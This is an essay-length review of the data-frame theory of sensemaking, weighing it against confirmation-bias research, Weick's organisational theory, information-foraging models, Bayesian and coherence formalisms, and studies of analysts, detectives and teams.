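In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha made an objection that helps Klein's side more. They pointed out that the participants' strategy in Wason's task, testing cases in which they expected a yes, is often a good one because it exposes a hypothesis that is too broad. It fails in this task because the typical first guess is too narrow.

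But this objection applies only to how people search for evidence. Nickerson also reviews experiments in which people were given the evidence. In some of them, people saw a few coloured beads drawn from a bag and estimated the proportions of the colours in it. Their confidence in a hypothesis could rise even when the colour they saw was equally probable whether the hypothesis was true or false. In a 1983 study by John Darley and Paget Gross, two groups watched the same video of a child taking a test but interpreted it differently. The group that believed she came from a wealthy background rated her ability above her school grade, while the group that believed she came from a poor one rated it below.

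### Analysts and the Ariane rocket

The 2007 chapter illustrates how an early frame can cause trouble with Emily Patterson's study of intelligence analysts who were misled by the first articles they read. *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 2001) describes an experiment of this type in detail.

Ten professional analysts with 7 to 30 years of experience had to explain why the first Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996 and what the consequences were. None was a specialist on the subject. They had three to four hours, a database of about 2,000 documents and simple search tools. The researchers left out two analysts because one studied the wrong accident and the other would not continue without a printer.

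Four of the remaining eight relied on at least some of the nine documents that the researchers considered the best. On average, these four spent 78 minutes on the analysis and read about 22 documents, and they made no false statements in their final briefings. The other four averaged 32 minutes and 7 documents. They made six false statements between them, although one made none.

One analyst concluded from an article published the day after the accident that the Cluster science programme, whose four satellites the rocket had been carrying, was finished. He didn't open later reports that said the satellites would be rebuilt. He also missed a conflict between two explanations of why the rocket had swivelled. When the researchers asked why he had stopped searching, he answered, "It doesn't look like anybody will have any different opinions." Another analyst noticed conflicting explanations of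 the swivel and chose the correct one because its source was later, more authoritative and not a translation.

A third kind of error fits the data-frame theory particularly well. An analyst said that insurance would cover the loss of the satellites. None of the documents he had opened said this, and the satellites were uninsured. Satellites usually are insured, so his general frame for a launch failure probably supplied the detail.

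The study supports the advice to keep looking more than it supports early commitment. Patterson and colleagues think persistence best explains the difference between the two groups. They examined nine other explanations and found little evidence for them. Their conclusion can only be tentative, because the study had eight participants, who chose for themselves how long to work. The main comparison is also weak evidence for the chapter's specific claim about first articles, because it concerns the quality of the documents the analysts relied on, not the order in which they read them. The Cluster error came from an article that appeared early in the news coverage, but the analyst may not have read it first.

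### A bias, or a frame at work?

In a passage that Commoncog quotes, the chapter argues that what looks like confirmation bias may be only "the use of a frame to guide information seeking", which need not be considered a bias. People have to look somewhere, and they use a frame to decide where. The information they find there will typically fit the frame. The brigadier general who found a whole tank company in the desert searched this way.

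This is a convincing account of search. Nobody can examine every patch of desert, and searching where a good frame points will usually turn up more than searching at random. The account also explains why people look for confirming evidence even when they have no stake in a question, which is puzzling if the bias comes only from wanting to be right.

The reply does not refute the existence of the bias, however. The chapter itself describes the misled analysts' later work as distorted, and explaining how the distortion arose doesn't make that work accurate. The reply also explains little about the beads and the video, where people misjudged evidence they already had. To this extent, Klein's group has renamed the bias and plausibly explained one of its causes.

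Commoncog goes further than the chapter and heads its discussion "There is no such thing as Confirmation Bias", though it then agrees that the tendency is real and only denies that it is a weakness. Its main example is the neonatal nurse, who looked for signs of infection after she began to doubt that the baby was well. Commoncog says she was seeking confirmation and was right to do so. But evidence of infection is evidence against "this baby is doing well", so she was taking a rival explanation seriously, as the bias researchers recommend.

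The chapter comes close to acknowledging this when it says that searching for disconfirming evidence may require a competing frame. The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion, because nobody can work out its denominator without some idea of what else could be true. The two sides thus agree on more than their slogans suggest. Even Nickerson closes by hoping only that people who know about the bias will be "a little cautious about making up one's mind quickly on important issues", which is compatible with having a first guess.

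There is still disagreement over whether experts ever do well by keeping several possibilities open from the start. According to Commoncog's account of the chapter, a single expert who succeeded this way would falsify the theory. The senior cardiologist who tested a whole set of competing diagnoses together seems to be such an expert. Commoncog adds that anyone who finds a counterexample should check whether someone else performs better, but that condition could be used to dismiss almost any case.

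The Army research provides little evidence for either side. Sieck and colleagues reasoned that if it is wise to avoid early closure, experts should be less confident than novices and follow more of the story lines in a scenario. In the Bosnia exercise, experts sounded slightly more confident than novices and spread their attention no more evenly across the story lines. But in the later experiment, officers with field experience suspended judgment more often than laypeople. None of these measures shows whether the people who kept an open mind understood the situation better.

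### When more information makes people surer

The advice to wait assumes that waiting improves judgment. The psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested something close to this in 1965. He gave 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, a real patient's life story in four instalments. After each, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man's behaviour and attitudes and estimated how many they had got right.

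Their accuracy hardly changed, from 26% after the first instalment to 28% after the last. Guessing would have given 20%. Their confidence rose from 33% to 53%, so they went from being slightly overconfident to thinking they were right almost twice as often as they were.

Both sides can use this result. For Klein's group, it shows that collecting more data is no substitute for a good frame. On Nickerson's view, Oskamp's judges may equally well have formed an early impression of the patient and interpreted each new chapter of his life to fit it. The experiment cannot decide between these readings because none of the judges were prevented from forming an early impression. The life story may also not have contained the answers, in which case the judges' mistake was to think that any way of reading it would help.

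Mary Omodei and her colleagues in Australia ran computer simulations in which people directed crews fighting spreading forest fires. They found that fuller information could lead to worse firefighting. The researchers suggested that people feel obliged to use whatever information and resources they have, even when these overload them. Their work concerns how well people control a fire under time pressure, whereas Oskamp's concerns how sure people are of a judgment.

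In contrast to both, the Ariane study found that the analysts who read three times as much made fewer mistakes. Their extra documents included better sources and corrections to earlier reports, whereas Oskamp's judges got more of the same life story. The amount of further information probably matters less than whether it could show that the first idea was wrong.

### When an early judgment deserves trust

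Daniel Kahneman, who with Amos Tversky founded modern research on cognitive bias, spent several years discussing these differences with Klein. In 2009 they published a joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, with the subtitle "A Failure to Disagree". They concluded that a person's quick judgment deserves trust under two conditions:

- The environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen.
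- The person has had the chance to learn these regularities through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

Firefighting and nursing often meet both conditions, but stock picking and long-range political forecasting usually do not, however experienced the person is. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is sound, because people can feel equally sure in both kinds of environment.

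These conditions concern how far to trust a first judgment, not whether to form one. But they also limit Klein's argument for forming one, because the environments where early hypotheses are least likely to be right are also those where people are least likely to discover their mistakes. An early frame is supposed to be safe because its expectations will fail visibly if it is wrong, which can happen only where feedback is prompt and clear. Firefighters can see within minutes that water isn't working on a fire, but a mistaken theory about a foreign governor may survive for months, since nearly everything he does can be made to fit it.

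Rudolph's doctors show that a good environment is not enough. Anaesthetists get unusually fast feedback, since monitors show the effects of their actions within minutes, yet 32 of the 39 trainees failed. Kahneman and Klein allowed for such cases, noting that professionals can be expert in some of their tasks and not in others. A trainee may have had thousands of hours of practice with routine anaesthetics and almost none with a partly blocked tube.

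### Trials of the remedies

Trials give a more mixed picture than Commoncog, which calls attempts to reduce bias a "dead end" compared with building expertise. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge reported on 290 graduate students who received a single training session against confirmation bias, some before and some after they worked on a business case. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and the students did not know it was connected to the training. Those who had already been trained were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed the initial hypothesis. The training therefore affected a realistic decision, though the students were not experts in launches.

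Formal comparison of hypotheses has done worse. Intelligence agencies have long taught analysis of competing hypotheses, a method developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst lists the hypotheses along one side of a table and the evidence along the other, marks where they conflict, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which seems a good way to avoid committing early. In a 2020 experiment by Christopher Karvetski, David Mandel and Daniel Irwin, the method did not make people's probability judgments more accurate, and it made them less consistent with one another. Averaging several people's judgments helped much more. Martha Whitesmith's 2020 book *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis* reports that the method did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people received information.

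One likely reason is that a person who does not know how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another will fill in the table badly. The results for doctors are slightly better. In 2022 Justine Staal and colleagues combined 29 studies of checklists and other reasoning aids that doctors could use at work, and found a small average improvement in diagnosis of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

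A trial that Sílvia Mamede and colleagues published in 2020 combined the two approaches by teaching doctors how competing diagnoses differ. Ninety-one trainee physicians in Brazil practised telling apart either diseases that cause jaundice or diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. A week later, the researchers primed them to think of a particular disease, then gave them cases that resembled it but had a different cause. Physicians who had practised with the relevant diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 on these cases, compared with 0.24 for those who had practised with the other diseases. The practice made no significant difference on cases where nothing had misled them.

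The trial used written cases and tested the influence of a recent example, which is not quite the same as confirmation bias. Still, it suggests a way to make an early hypothesis less dangerous. The physicians had learned which findings to expect if their first idea was wrong, but were not told to wait or to doubt themselves. Even so, they misdiagnosed more than half of the misleading cases.

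## Rival theories and formal models

Klein's group and the researchers who study bias disagree about how people should weigh evidence, but both describe an individual judging a situation that already exists. Other accounts of sensemaking start with a group of people, the effort of handling information, or a chain of processing steps. Some conflict with the data-frame theory, while others describe the same activity at a different scale.

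### Weick: acting first and explaining later

Karl Weick set out his general theory in *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995), two years after his analysis of Mann Gulch. The Cynefin wiki's *Schools of sense-making* quotes what may be his most cited line, "How can I know what I think until I see what I say?" In Weick's theory, people speak or act, then look back on what they said or did. They pick out a few cues, talk them over with others, and settle on an account that is plausible enough to act on. Their next action gives them something new to explain. Their sense of who they are also affects which accounts they accept.

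Weick often told a story about Hungarian soldiers lost in a snowstorm in the Alps. One of them found a map in his pocket, which calmed them enough to make camp, wait out the storm and find their way down. Their lieutenant then saw that the map showed the Pyrenees. (The story comes from a poem by the Czech writer Miroslav Holub and may not be true.) Joe, the student pilot, got lost even though he had the right map.

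Weick's best argument is that people partly make the situations they have to understand. In Kosovo, the commander who withdrew the students' escort helped create the fear he then had to explain. The data-frame theory treats action mainly as a way to get more data. It can describe how the commander interpreted the empty bus, but it does not specifically account for how he helped empty it, or for how colleagues' calm can make a wrong frame look safe.

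The two theories differ less about time than they seem to. Weick describes sensemaking as looking back, while Klein's group defines it partly as an effort to anticipate. But expectations come from past events, and Captain B. was explaining a collision that had already happened.

Weick and Klein's group disagree more seriously about accuracy. Weick holds that people need a plausible account more than an accurate one. According to Hutton, Klein's group judges sensemaking by whether it supports action and whether it matches external events. The wrong map could help the soldiers in Weick's story because almost any confident movement was better than freezing, and they could check the slope in front of them as they went. A pilot who confidently follows the wrong map uses up fuel. A plausible account is probably enough when people can easily correct their course, but relying on one is much riskier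 otherwise.

Weick's critics Robin Holt and Joep Cornelissen object that organisational research concentrates on moments when shared conventions fail and neglects how people make sense of ordinary working life. The same objection applies to the data-frame theory, in which sensemaking usually starts with a surprise. Weick's account also omits much of the role of power, although a senior person's explanation may be accepted regardless of the data.

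The theories mostly work on different scales, though. Hutton notes that researchers mainly use Weick's theory to explain major events in organisations after they have happened. A full account of Mann Gulch would need each man's frame and how the crew's behaviour supported or undermined it.

### The learning loop and its costs

At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Russell, Stefik and colleagues (1993), in *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*, treated sensemaking as work that takes time and asked how people reduce its cost. Their main case was a Xerox team that designed a general training course on laser printers in 1989. The team had to find out what 21 printers had in common, and each printer came with 10 to 20 documents of up to 300 pages. Russell and colleagues describe the work as a "learning loop":

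1. People look for a representation, such as a form with slots for a part's name, function and typical faults.
2. They find data in the documents and fill in the form.
3. Some data have no place in the form, and some slots stay empty. The researchers call these leftovers residue.
4. The residue leads people to change the form, and they go back to filling it in.
5. They use the completed forms for their task, in this case planning the course.

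Residue resembles data that conflict with a frame, and changing the form resembles reframing. But people in this model also change a representation that contains no error, because a different one is easier to use. The printer team's third form did not make clear whether a piece of a printer was a subsystem or a component, so two people could reasonably describe the same machine in different ways. The fourth form removed the ambiguity, which allowed a computer program to group similar parts.

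The researchers write the total cost as a simple sum:

C(total) = C(finding a representation) + C(filling it in) + C(finding data) + C(the task itself)

More effort on one step of sensemaking can reduce the effort needed for others. Finding and encoding the data took more than three-quarters of the printer project's time, with three groups each working through about 190 pages a day for five months. The later steps then took little effort, and the designers compared two to three times as many properties as before and, by their own estimate, tried about ten times as many ways of ordering the topics.

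The data-frame theory has no comparable account of the time and effort sensemaking takes, although these help to explain when people stop. Russell and colleagues expect people to keep improving their answer until the deadline arrives or more time would improve it too little. Their account fits the airline crew who turned back without a diagnosis better than the idea that people stop when data and frame agree.

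To model people who repeat the same kind of task, such as analysts who write a monthly newsletter, the researchers borrowed mathematics from biologists' studies of how animals look for food. In an invented example, an analyst searches for nine hours to find one good report, then spends an hour reading it and learns ten useful facts. That is an average of one fact an hour, so a poor report that yields two facts an hour is also worth reading. If a new search tool finds a good report in only one hour, the analyst gets ten facts in two hours, or five an hour, and should ignore the poor report. Faster access to information should therefore make people more selective.

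Russell and colleagues found the learning loop in every case they studied, but they drew the diagrams of those cases themselves, which weakens the evidence. They call the model preliminary and acknowledge that the food-searching mathematics fails when several people work at once or when the goal changes. Ease of use is also a poor guide to whether a belief is true, since Joe's belief that he was on course took very little effort to use but was wrong.

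### Pirolli and Card: two loops for analysts

Two members of the Xerox group, Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, later applied these ideas to intelligence analysis. Stefik recalls that they had brought the mathematical modelling to the earlier project. Their 2005 paper, based on the first results of a study of analysts, divides the work into two loops.

In the foraging loop, analysts search their sources, put anything that might be relevant into a "shoebox", and copy the useful passages into an evidence file. In the sensemaking loop, they arrange the evidence in a schema such as a timeline, build a case for one or more hypotheses, and present the result. They can go back at any point. An analyst who doubts a hypothesis may look for support in the evidence file, then in the shoebox, and finally in the original sources.

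This model is more useful than the data-frame theory for locating a problem in an analyst's work, because every step produces something another person can inspect. If the crucial report never reached the shoebox, the analyst needed a better search, but more searching would not have helped if the report was in the evidence file and the analyst ignored it.

The two accounts complement each other in the case of the Ariane analyst who stopped searching because he expected no different opinions. In Pirolli and Card's model, this would be a decision that more foraging was not worth the effort. In the data-frame theory, he valued the unread reports so little because his frame led him to expect agreement. An analyst cannot estimate the value of unread material without some idea of what it contains.

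Pirolli and Card's model allows hypotheses to direct a search from the start, so the order of its steps does not require analysts to gather evidence before interpreting it. Such a requirement could conflict with the data-frame theory. Their model describes the flow of documents and notes, while the data-frame theory describes how someone decides a passage is worth copying.

### From data to understanding in stages

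The staged view directly conflicts with the data-frame theory. It holds that people collect data, organise them into information, develop it into knowledge, and then reach understanding. Hutton finds the idea in a US Army manual on command and control, and Commoncog describes a version for investors in which data lead to information, insight, decisions and profit.

Its appeal is clear in a large organisation, where someone has to record radio messages before anyone knows which will matter, and that person is rarely the one who judges what the enemy intends. Early records also let people reconsider a case later. A nurse can go back to a baby's chart and reinterpret a measurement that seemed harmless in the morning.

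Problems arise when people select data at the first stage and interpret them only at a later one. If a clerk had sorted the reports in the Bosnia exercise and passed on only those about food and shelter for the winter, the clerk would have dropped the report of the blocked sewage system before anyone could connect it with cholera. Hutton similarly argues that the phrase "connecting the dots" makes sense only in hindsight, because people first have to decide what counts as a dot.

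One theory cannot refute another without evidence, so Commoncog goes too far in writing that the data-frame theory shows the staged view "cannot be true". Reading more helped the Ariane analysts but hardly improved the accuracy of Oskamp's judges, which is fairly good evidence against the simplest staged view, in which more data reliably bring more understanding. A staged model in which understanding guided the next round of data collection would avoid most of the criticism, and would be much closer to the data-frame theory.

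### Frames as hypotheses under Bayes' rule

All these accounts use words and diagrams, so it is often unclear exactly what they predict. Klein's group has at least linked one theory from field research to laboratory psychology. In a passage that Hutton quotes, Klein and his colleagues explain the recognition-primed decision model as a combination of three mental shortcuts that psychologists had already studied. They add that decades of laboratory work on those shortcuts had not led anyone to the model. The data-frame theory might also consist of simpler parts that researchers can specify precisely.

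Bayes' rule is the obvious place to start, because it gives an exact way to revise a belief in the light of evidence. If a frame is a hypothesis, the rule in its simplest form is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the same measure of evidence that Nickerson uses. In an example with invented numbers, Joe starts out thinking the odds are 19 to 1 that he is on course. Seeing a town that looks too large is twice as likely if he is off course, so he divides the odds by 2. Seeing a runway far from its expected heading is 15 times as likely if he is off course, so he then divides by 15.

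| What Joe has seen | Odds of being on course | Probability of being on course |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 19 to 1 | .95 |
| A town that looks too large | 9.5 to 1 | .90 |
| A runway far from its expected heading | 0.63 to 1 | .39 |

Unlike the data-frame model, the calculation represents gradual doubt. Joe can become slightly less sure after the town without noticeably questioning his frame. Several small discrepancies also add up, so he doesn't need one dramatic cue.

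A knowledge shield also fits into this model. When Joe supposes that the town has grown since the map came out, he raises the probability of seeing a town that size if he is on course. If that lowers the likelihood ratio from 2 to 1.2, seeing the town hardly changes his belief. His explanation is reasonable only if towns often grow that much.

The data-frame theory lacks a rule for when to check a frame, but comparing the expected loss from not checking with the time a check takes provides one. Suppose that Joe would lose 100 minutes if he were off course without noticing, and that a careful check of the landmarks would take 7 minutes and always reveal the error. At the start, the expected loss from not checking is 5% of 100 minutes, or 5 minutes, so a check is not worthwhile. After the town, the expected loss is about 9.5 minutes, so he should check even though he is still 90% sure of his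 position.

The calculation also multiplies the ratios, which is valid only if the two cues are independent of each other both when Joe is on course and when he is off it. A badly made map could produce both discrepancies, and together they would then be weaker evidence than the table suggests.

A more basic problem is that someone had to choose the cues before doing the arithmetic. Joe paid attention to the trees only once he had doubts. Bayes' rule gives the implications of the trees, but this version of it doesn't predict whether he will notice them.

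The rule also cannot add a hypothesis. The major in Afghanistan at first considered only whether the governor was hostile or naive. If the calculation includes only those two possibilities, their probabilities must add up to 1, so more evidence can only move belief from one to the other. Bridge-building, which he had not considered, stays at zero. A third hypothesis called "something else" would leave room for doubt, but nobody can say how probable the evidence is under an explanation nobody has thought of.

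Some Bayesian models can produce new hypotheses by combining simpler parts. In 2008 the cognitive scientists Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum published a program that finds the kind of structure that best fits a set of data, such as a tree for animals or a ring for colours. This is a little like choosing between a story and a map as a frame, and it shows that reframing can be treated formally. But the researchers gave the program a finished table of data and a set of rules for building structures, so it did not have to select what to observe.

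### Explanatory coherence

In a 1989 paper, the philosopher Paul Thagard formalised a different idea, that people accept the most coherent set of beliefs. His program, ECHO, represents each observation and each hypothesis as a node in a network.

1. A positive link joins a hypothesis to each observation it helps to explain.
2. A negative link joins hypotheses that contradict each other.
3. Observations get some support of their own, because people have reason to believe what they have observed.
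4. If an explanation needs several hypotheses together, the program divides the strength of the link among them, which favours simpler explanations.
5. The program adjusts all the nodes again and again until they stop changing. It then accepts the hypotheses with positive values and rejects those with negative ones.

In Joe's case, "I am off course" explains the town, the runway and the trees by itself. "I am on course" explains them only if the town has grown, the map has the wrong runway heading, and there is some separate excuse for the trees. Each excuse weakens the explanation it supports, so ECHO penalises a frame that depends on many knowledge shields. ECHO can also reject an observation that conflicts with everything else, much as a person preserves a good frame by discounting a faulty reading.

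ECHO makes precise the claim that sensemaking stops when data and frame agree. The network stops when further adjustment makes no difference, but it can still settle on a wrong answer, as Joe did after the first town.

Thagard applied the program to two murder trials and to scientific disputes, including the one between Lavoisier's oxygen theory and the older phlogiston theory. These cases show that the program can reproduce verdicts people have already reached, but Thagard had to decide what explained what, and he knew how each case had ended. Better evidence comes from experiments in which Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall found in 1993 that people preferred explanations that covered more facts and needed fewer assumptions, as the theory predicts.

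ECHO avoids the invented probabilities of the Bayesian calculation, but someone must supply the links. Like that calculation, it starts with a list of hypotheses and observations, so it leaves out the same two parts of sensemaking and is mainly a model of comparing frames.

### A simulated analyst

Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2013) built the most detailed computer model to draw on the data-frame theory, which they present in *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture*. The model uses ACT-R, a general simulation of human thinking with separate modules for vision, memory, goals and action. This approach assumes that sensemaking consists of simpler processes. *The Parietal Cortex in Sensemaking* likewise describes abduction as plausibly the core of sensemaking but dependent on perception, attention, memory and other basic abilities.

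The model and 45 employees of the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation, did the same six tasks with simulated intelligence maps. Participants estimated how likely each of several groups was to be responsible for a new event. They could not use paper or a calculator.

- In the first three tasks, they saw where the groups had been active before and judged the new event by its location. There were two groups at first and then four. The third task added a road network, so that distance along the roads mattered.
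- In the fourth and fifth tasks, they received clues one at a time and revised their estimates with rules from a handbook. One rule made a group twice as likely as any other if the event fell inside its territory.
- In the sixth task, they chose three of four further types of clue and the order in which to see them.

After making their estimates, participants divided resources among the groups and scored points for what they had put on the right one.

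For the clue-based tasks, the researchers gave the model stored examples, each consisting of a starting probability, a multiplying factor and the correct result. They compare these examples to frames. Given a new problem, the model retrieves many examples at once and blends their results, giving more weight to examples similar to the problem, rather than calculating the answer. Blending pulls answers towards the middle, so the model usually adjusts the starting probability too little.

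Lebiere and colleagues scored how well the model's estimates matched people's, from 0 (no better than giving every group the same probability) to 1 (a perfect match). The model's overall score, which used a different measure for the choice of clues in the sixth task, was above .7. They also compared people's certainty with that of a perfect Bayesian reasoner. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Bayesian's certainty in the first task was .511, while people averaged .113 and the model .076. Across all the tasks, the model accounted for about 65% of the variation in people's certainty (R² = .645).

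This is a good result for one model that used the same settings throughout, but the averages don't show some of its failures. In the second task, the model matched people's average performance much better than it matched their changes from trial to trial. When participants in the fourth task learned whose territory the event was in, they tended to become too certain, while the model's estimates remained too cautious. Those estimates still scored .905 for similarity, so a model can closely match people's numbers and get the direction of their bias wrong. The paper's claim that the model "correctly predicted both the presence and degree of four biases" is therefore a little too strong.

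The researchers write that they did not engineer the biases, but they did choose some of the model's strategies. For example, the model raises the probability of the groups a clue favours but does not lower the others. Some of the agreement with people may come from the programmers' sensible choices rather than from the basic design of ACT-R.

The study's tasks limit its value as a test of the data-frame theory. Participants knew all the possible groups in advance, and the handbook told them what each clue meant. They had no reason to suspect an unlisted group or doubt the handbook. The model therefore simulates how people weigh and sometimes select evidence within a frame, but not how they give up a frame and find another.

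### Which claims could turn out to be false

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory should rule out some possible observations. Klein, Moon and Hoffman presented the data-frame theory in 2006 as a source of testable hypotheses, and parts of it meet Popper's standard. Other parts are definitions, or are so loose that almost any result would fit them.

| Assertion | What would count against it | How testable it is |
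|---|---|---|
| People find it hard to use an anchor from one frame in another | They reuse old anchors as easily as they use new cues | Testable now |
| Experts notice violated expectations sooner | Novices notice them equally soon or sooner | Testable now |
| Sensemaking stops when data and frame agree | People stop although they know the two disagree | Testable, and some airline cases already contradict it |
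| A frame rests on at most three or four anchors | An explanation depends on six or seven separate cues | Testable only with a fixed rule for counting anchors |
| Experts and novices use the same strategies | The groups differ in strategy when their knowledge is equal | Testable only if "knowledge" excludes strategies |
| Six activities are enough to describe sensemaking | A case fits none of them | Hard to test, because the definitions can stretch |
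| Data and frames shape each other | No obvious result | Too general to test |

Commoncog suggests that the numerical claims about anchors and frames may be the only part of the theory that is new to readers. These claims are also among the easiest to refute, whereas no experiment could contradict most of the parts that seem obvious. This may explain why the theory is so persuasive. People recognise their own thinking in it, as they would in many other descriptions that could not be tested.

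Sieck and colleagues listed 13 assertions in the first year of the Army project. The first defines sensemaking as fitting data into a frame, and no observation could show that a definition is false. Another is a factual claim, that experts and novices use the same strategies. Yet in the third year the team proposed that experts who meet an anomaly may be more likely to question a critical assumption, while novices make shallow additions to the frame. That hypothesis was reasonable to test, but the six-activity model could have accommodated either result because it allows the activities to occur in any order.

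Hutton distinguishes between weak and strong models of thinking at work. Weak models help describe an event afterwards but do not predict, while strong models represent thinking as a continuous loop between a person and the environment. The data-frame theory includes this loop, but the loop alone does not produce predictions, because a researcher can fit it to almost any incident by deciding later which observation changed which belief. To make a prediction, the researcher has to state beforehand which cue a person will notice, or how long the person will keep a frame.

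Showing people the same cues in different orders would be a useful first test. Bayes' rule gives the same final answer whatever the order, as long as the cues keep the same likelihood ratios. The data-frame theory predicts that early cues will have more influence because they anchor the frame. But a bias towards early evidence would not establish the theory, because a model that revises its first estimate too little would also predict this bias.

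The claim about reusing anchors is more distinctive. Under Bayes' rule, a cue that supported one hypothesis can support another without difficulty. Researchers could test the claim by leading two groups to the same wrong explanation and then giving both equally strong evidence for the right one. For one group, the right explanation would depend on the cue that had anchored the wrong one, and for the other it would depend on a cue that nobody had used. If the data-frame theory is right, people who have to reuse the anchor should take longer to change their minds. The researchers would have to identify the anchor before presenting this evidence, perhaps by asking people which fact their explanation could not do without.

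## Sensemaking by teams and with computer tools

Joe, the student pilot, both saw the runways and had the flight plan he used to interpret them. In many organisations, one person picks out the data and someone else has the frame. The theory then has to explain how a frame can guide the search for data when the people searching may not know what the frame is.

### A signals-intelligence cell

Simon Attfield, Ashley Wheat and colleagues studied this problem in the beach-landing exercise, where analysts identified enemy units from intercepted radio messages. According to *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, the analyst was a member of a small team, or cell.

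| Role | What the person receives | What the person passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor | Enemy radio broadcasts | The direction of each broadcast and some of its content |
| Direction finder | Reports from several interceptors | Positions worked out by triangulation, with frequencies, call signs and message excerpts |
| Analyst | The direction finder's reports | Regular summaries of the situation |
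| Supervisor | The analyst's summaries | Priorities for what to look for next |

The priorities go back down the chain to the interceptors, so the analyst's conclusions affect what the cell hears next. This is the loop between data and frame, spread over several people. The analyst never hears most of the radio traffic. If an interceptor leaves out a sentence because it seems trivial, the analyst cannot recover it when a new frame would make it important, whereas Joe could remember the oversized town.

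The analyst's printed tables of radios and call signs are also part of the loop. They are frames that other people compiled, perhaps over many years, so the analyst does not need to memorise which radios a regiment uses. A message on a frequency outside every listed range stands out and might lead the analyst to consider whether the sender is a civilian. But a new enemy radio that used a familiar frequency would not stand out, and every analyst with the same table would make the same mistake.

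When analysts put their frames on paper, researchers can watch them cross out a row instead of inferring a belief from an interview. But the researchers observed only two analysts, with 24 and 34 years of experience, in one session each, and the two trainers who had designed the scenario played the other roles. The study provides good detail on how an analyst uses tables, but it is weaker evidence of how a real cell decides what to collect.

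### Crime scenes and detectives

Crime scene examiners are supposed to work without a theory of who committed the crime. They recover fingerprints, fibres and other items, which forensic scientists analyse and a senior investigator interprets. An examiner who already suspected the victim's husband might collect only evidence against him, and the scientists and investigator could not correct the omission.

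The theory can accommodate this, although it seems to contradict the claim that people need a frame to select data. An examiner cannot collect everything in a house and has to choose. In studies by Chris Baber and his colleagues, experienced examiners were better than trainees at seeing how a laboratory might examine an item, and they used this to decide what to recover. They also spent less time thinking about how the criminal had operated. They had a frame for where usable evidence is likely to be, rather than for the crime itself. The example suggests that an organisation can choose which frame its collectors use.

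Detectives form a theory of the crime early. In *Investigative sense-making in criminal contexts*, Ormerod, Barrett and Taylor (2012) report a study in which 44 British detectives interpreted short written reports. In one report, a grandmother had found marks on a four-year-old boy and mentioned that his mother's new boyfriend had convictions for assault. Of the detectives, 88% thought abuse was the most likely explanation, and 65% suggested the boyfriend was responsible. In another report, a man lay unconscious with knife wounds in a flat that appeared to be locked. Here 64% suggested an assault, while 31% thought attempted suicide was at least as likely.

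The detectives most often mentioned cues that would matter in court, such as whether the boy's injuries were deliberate. Ormerod and colleagues take this as a sign that legal definitions serve as scripts. Their interpretation is plausible, but their figures contain a mistake. They write that 35% of the detectives mentioned the boyfriend's convictions, including everyone who blamed him, which is impossible if 65% blamed him.

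Ormerod and colleagues also describe insurance investigators who adopt a "framework of innocence" when they suspect fraud. An investigator assumes that the claim is honest and works out what should then be true, which is a strong way to test the claim. The investigator uses the frame's expectations without believing the frame, so a person can apparently get the main benefit of an early hypothesis without committing to it.

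### Values, actions and objects

Attfield, Fields and Baber draw partly on the crime scene studies to argue for extending the theory. They want it to separate general frames from beliefs about a particular case, and also to cover what people value, what they do, and the objects they think with.

People try to make sense of a situation because of their values. Journalists at a British national newspaper began the day by browsing news agency reports and local papers. They had no particular article in mind, but they wanted a story that was original, newsworthy and true. When they found one and the editor agreed, those general values became a specific goal. Values can also conflict. If paramedics, police and reporters all want to enter a crime scene, the examiner can guard the perimeter more closely or take extra samples from everyone who goes in, to rule those people out later.

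The data-frame theory already holds that a fire commander and an arson investigator look for different things in the same burning house, but it treats their purposes as given. Attfield, Fields and Baber add that making sense of a situation can change what a person is trying to achieve, as it did for the captain who stopped fighting the apartment fire and began evacuating the residents.

More radically, they argue that the result of sensemaking can be an action that a person could not easily put into words. For example, two ballroom dancers make sense of each other's movements by moving. An examiner looking for fingerprints on a wine bottle turns it against the light with one hand and twirls the brush with the other, adjusting each movement to what the last one revealed.

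These are good examples of skilled perception, but including them makes the theory harder to define. If a practised movement counts as a frame, sensemaking is no longer limited to deliberate effort and covers almost everything a skilled person does. The Aegis commander's weapons lock already illustrates the narrower point that people act in order to understand.

The proposal about objects is probably the most useful of the three. Under this proposal, a crime report form is itself the frame, and an examiner elaborates it by filling in the blanks. A partly completed form also shows the next person what remains to be done. Designers can act on this proposal because a form is much easier to change than a person's habits of thought.

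### How a team questions its frame

In 2010 Gary Klein, Sterling Wiggins and Cynthia Dominguez applied the theory to teams directly. They defined team sensemaking as the way a team coordinates its efforts to explain the current situation and anticipate what will happen, usually under uncertainty. They kept the activities of the individual model and described what each can look like in a group:

- One member may announce a frame, or several may work it out together.
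- The team may appoint a devil's advocate to question the frame, or agree in advance on a "tripwire", an event that would show it is wrong.
- Members may compare frames until they reach a consensus, or leave the choice to the leader.
- Some members may collect data while others combine them, provided that each group knows what the other needs.

A team should have an advantage in questioning a frame, because its members can notice different things. It loses that advantage if the others simply accept one member's view, as the airline captain accepted his first officer's diagnosis of a fuel leak.

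The individual theory has no rule for when to abandon a frame, but a team can use a tripwire to set in advance when it will reconsider one. A team that agrees to reconsider if the water has not cooled a room within two minutes will find it harder to explain the heat away. Tripwires work only for failures the team can foresee, however. The 2010 paper mainly describes these arrangements and illustrates them with incidents, so it does not establish which works best.

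### The warning about automatic fusion

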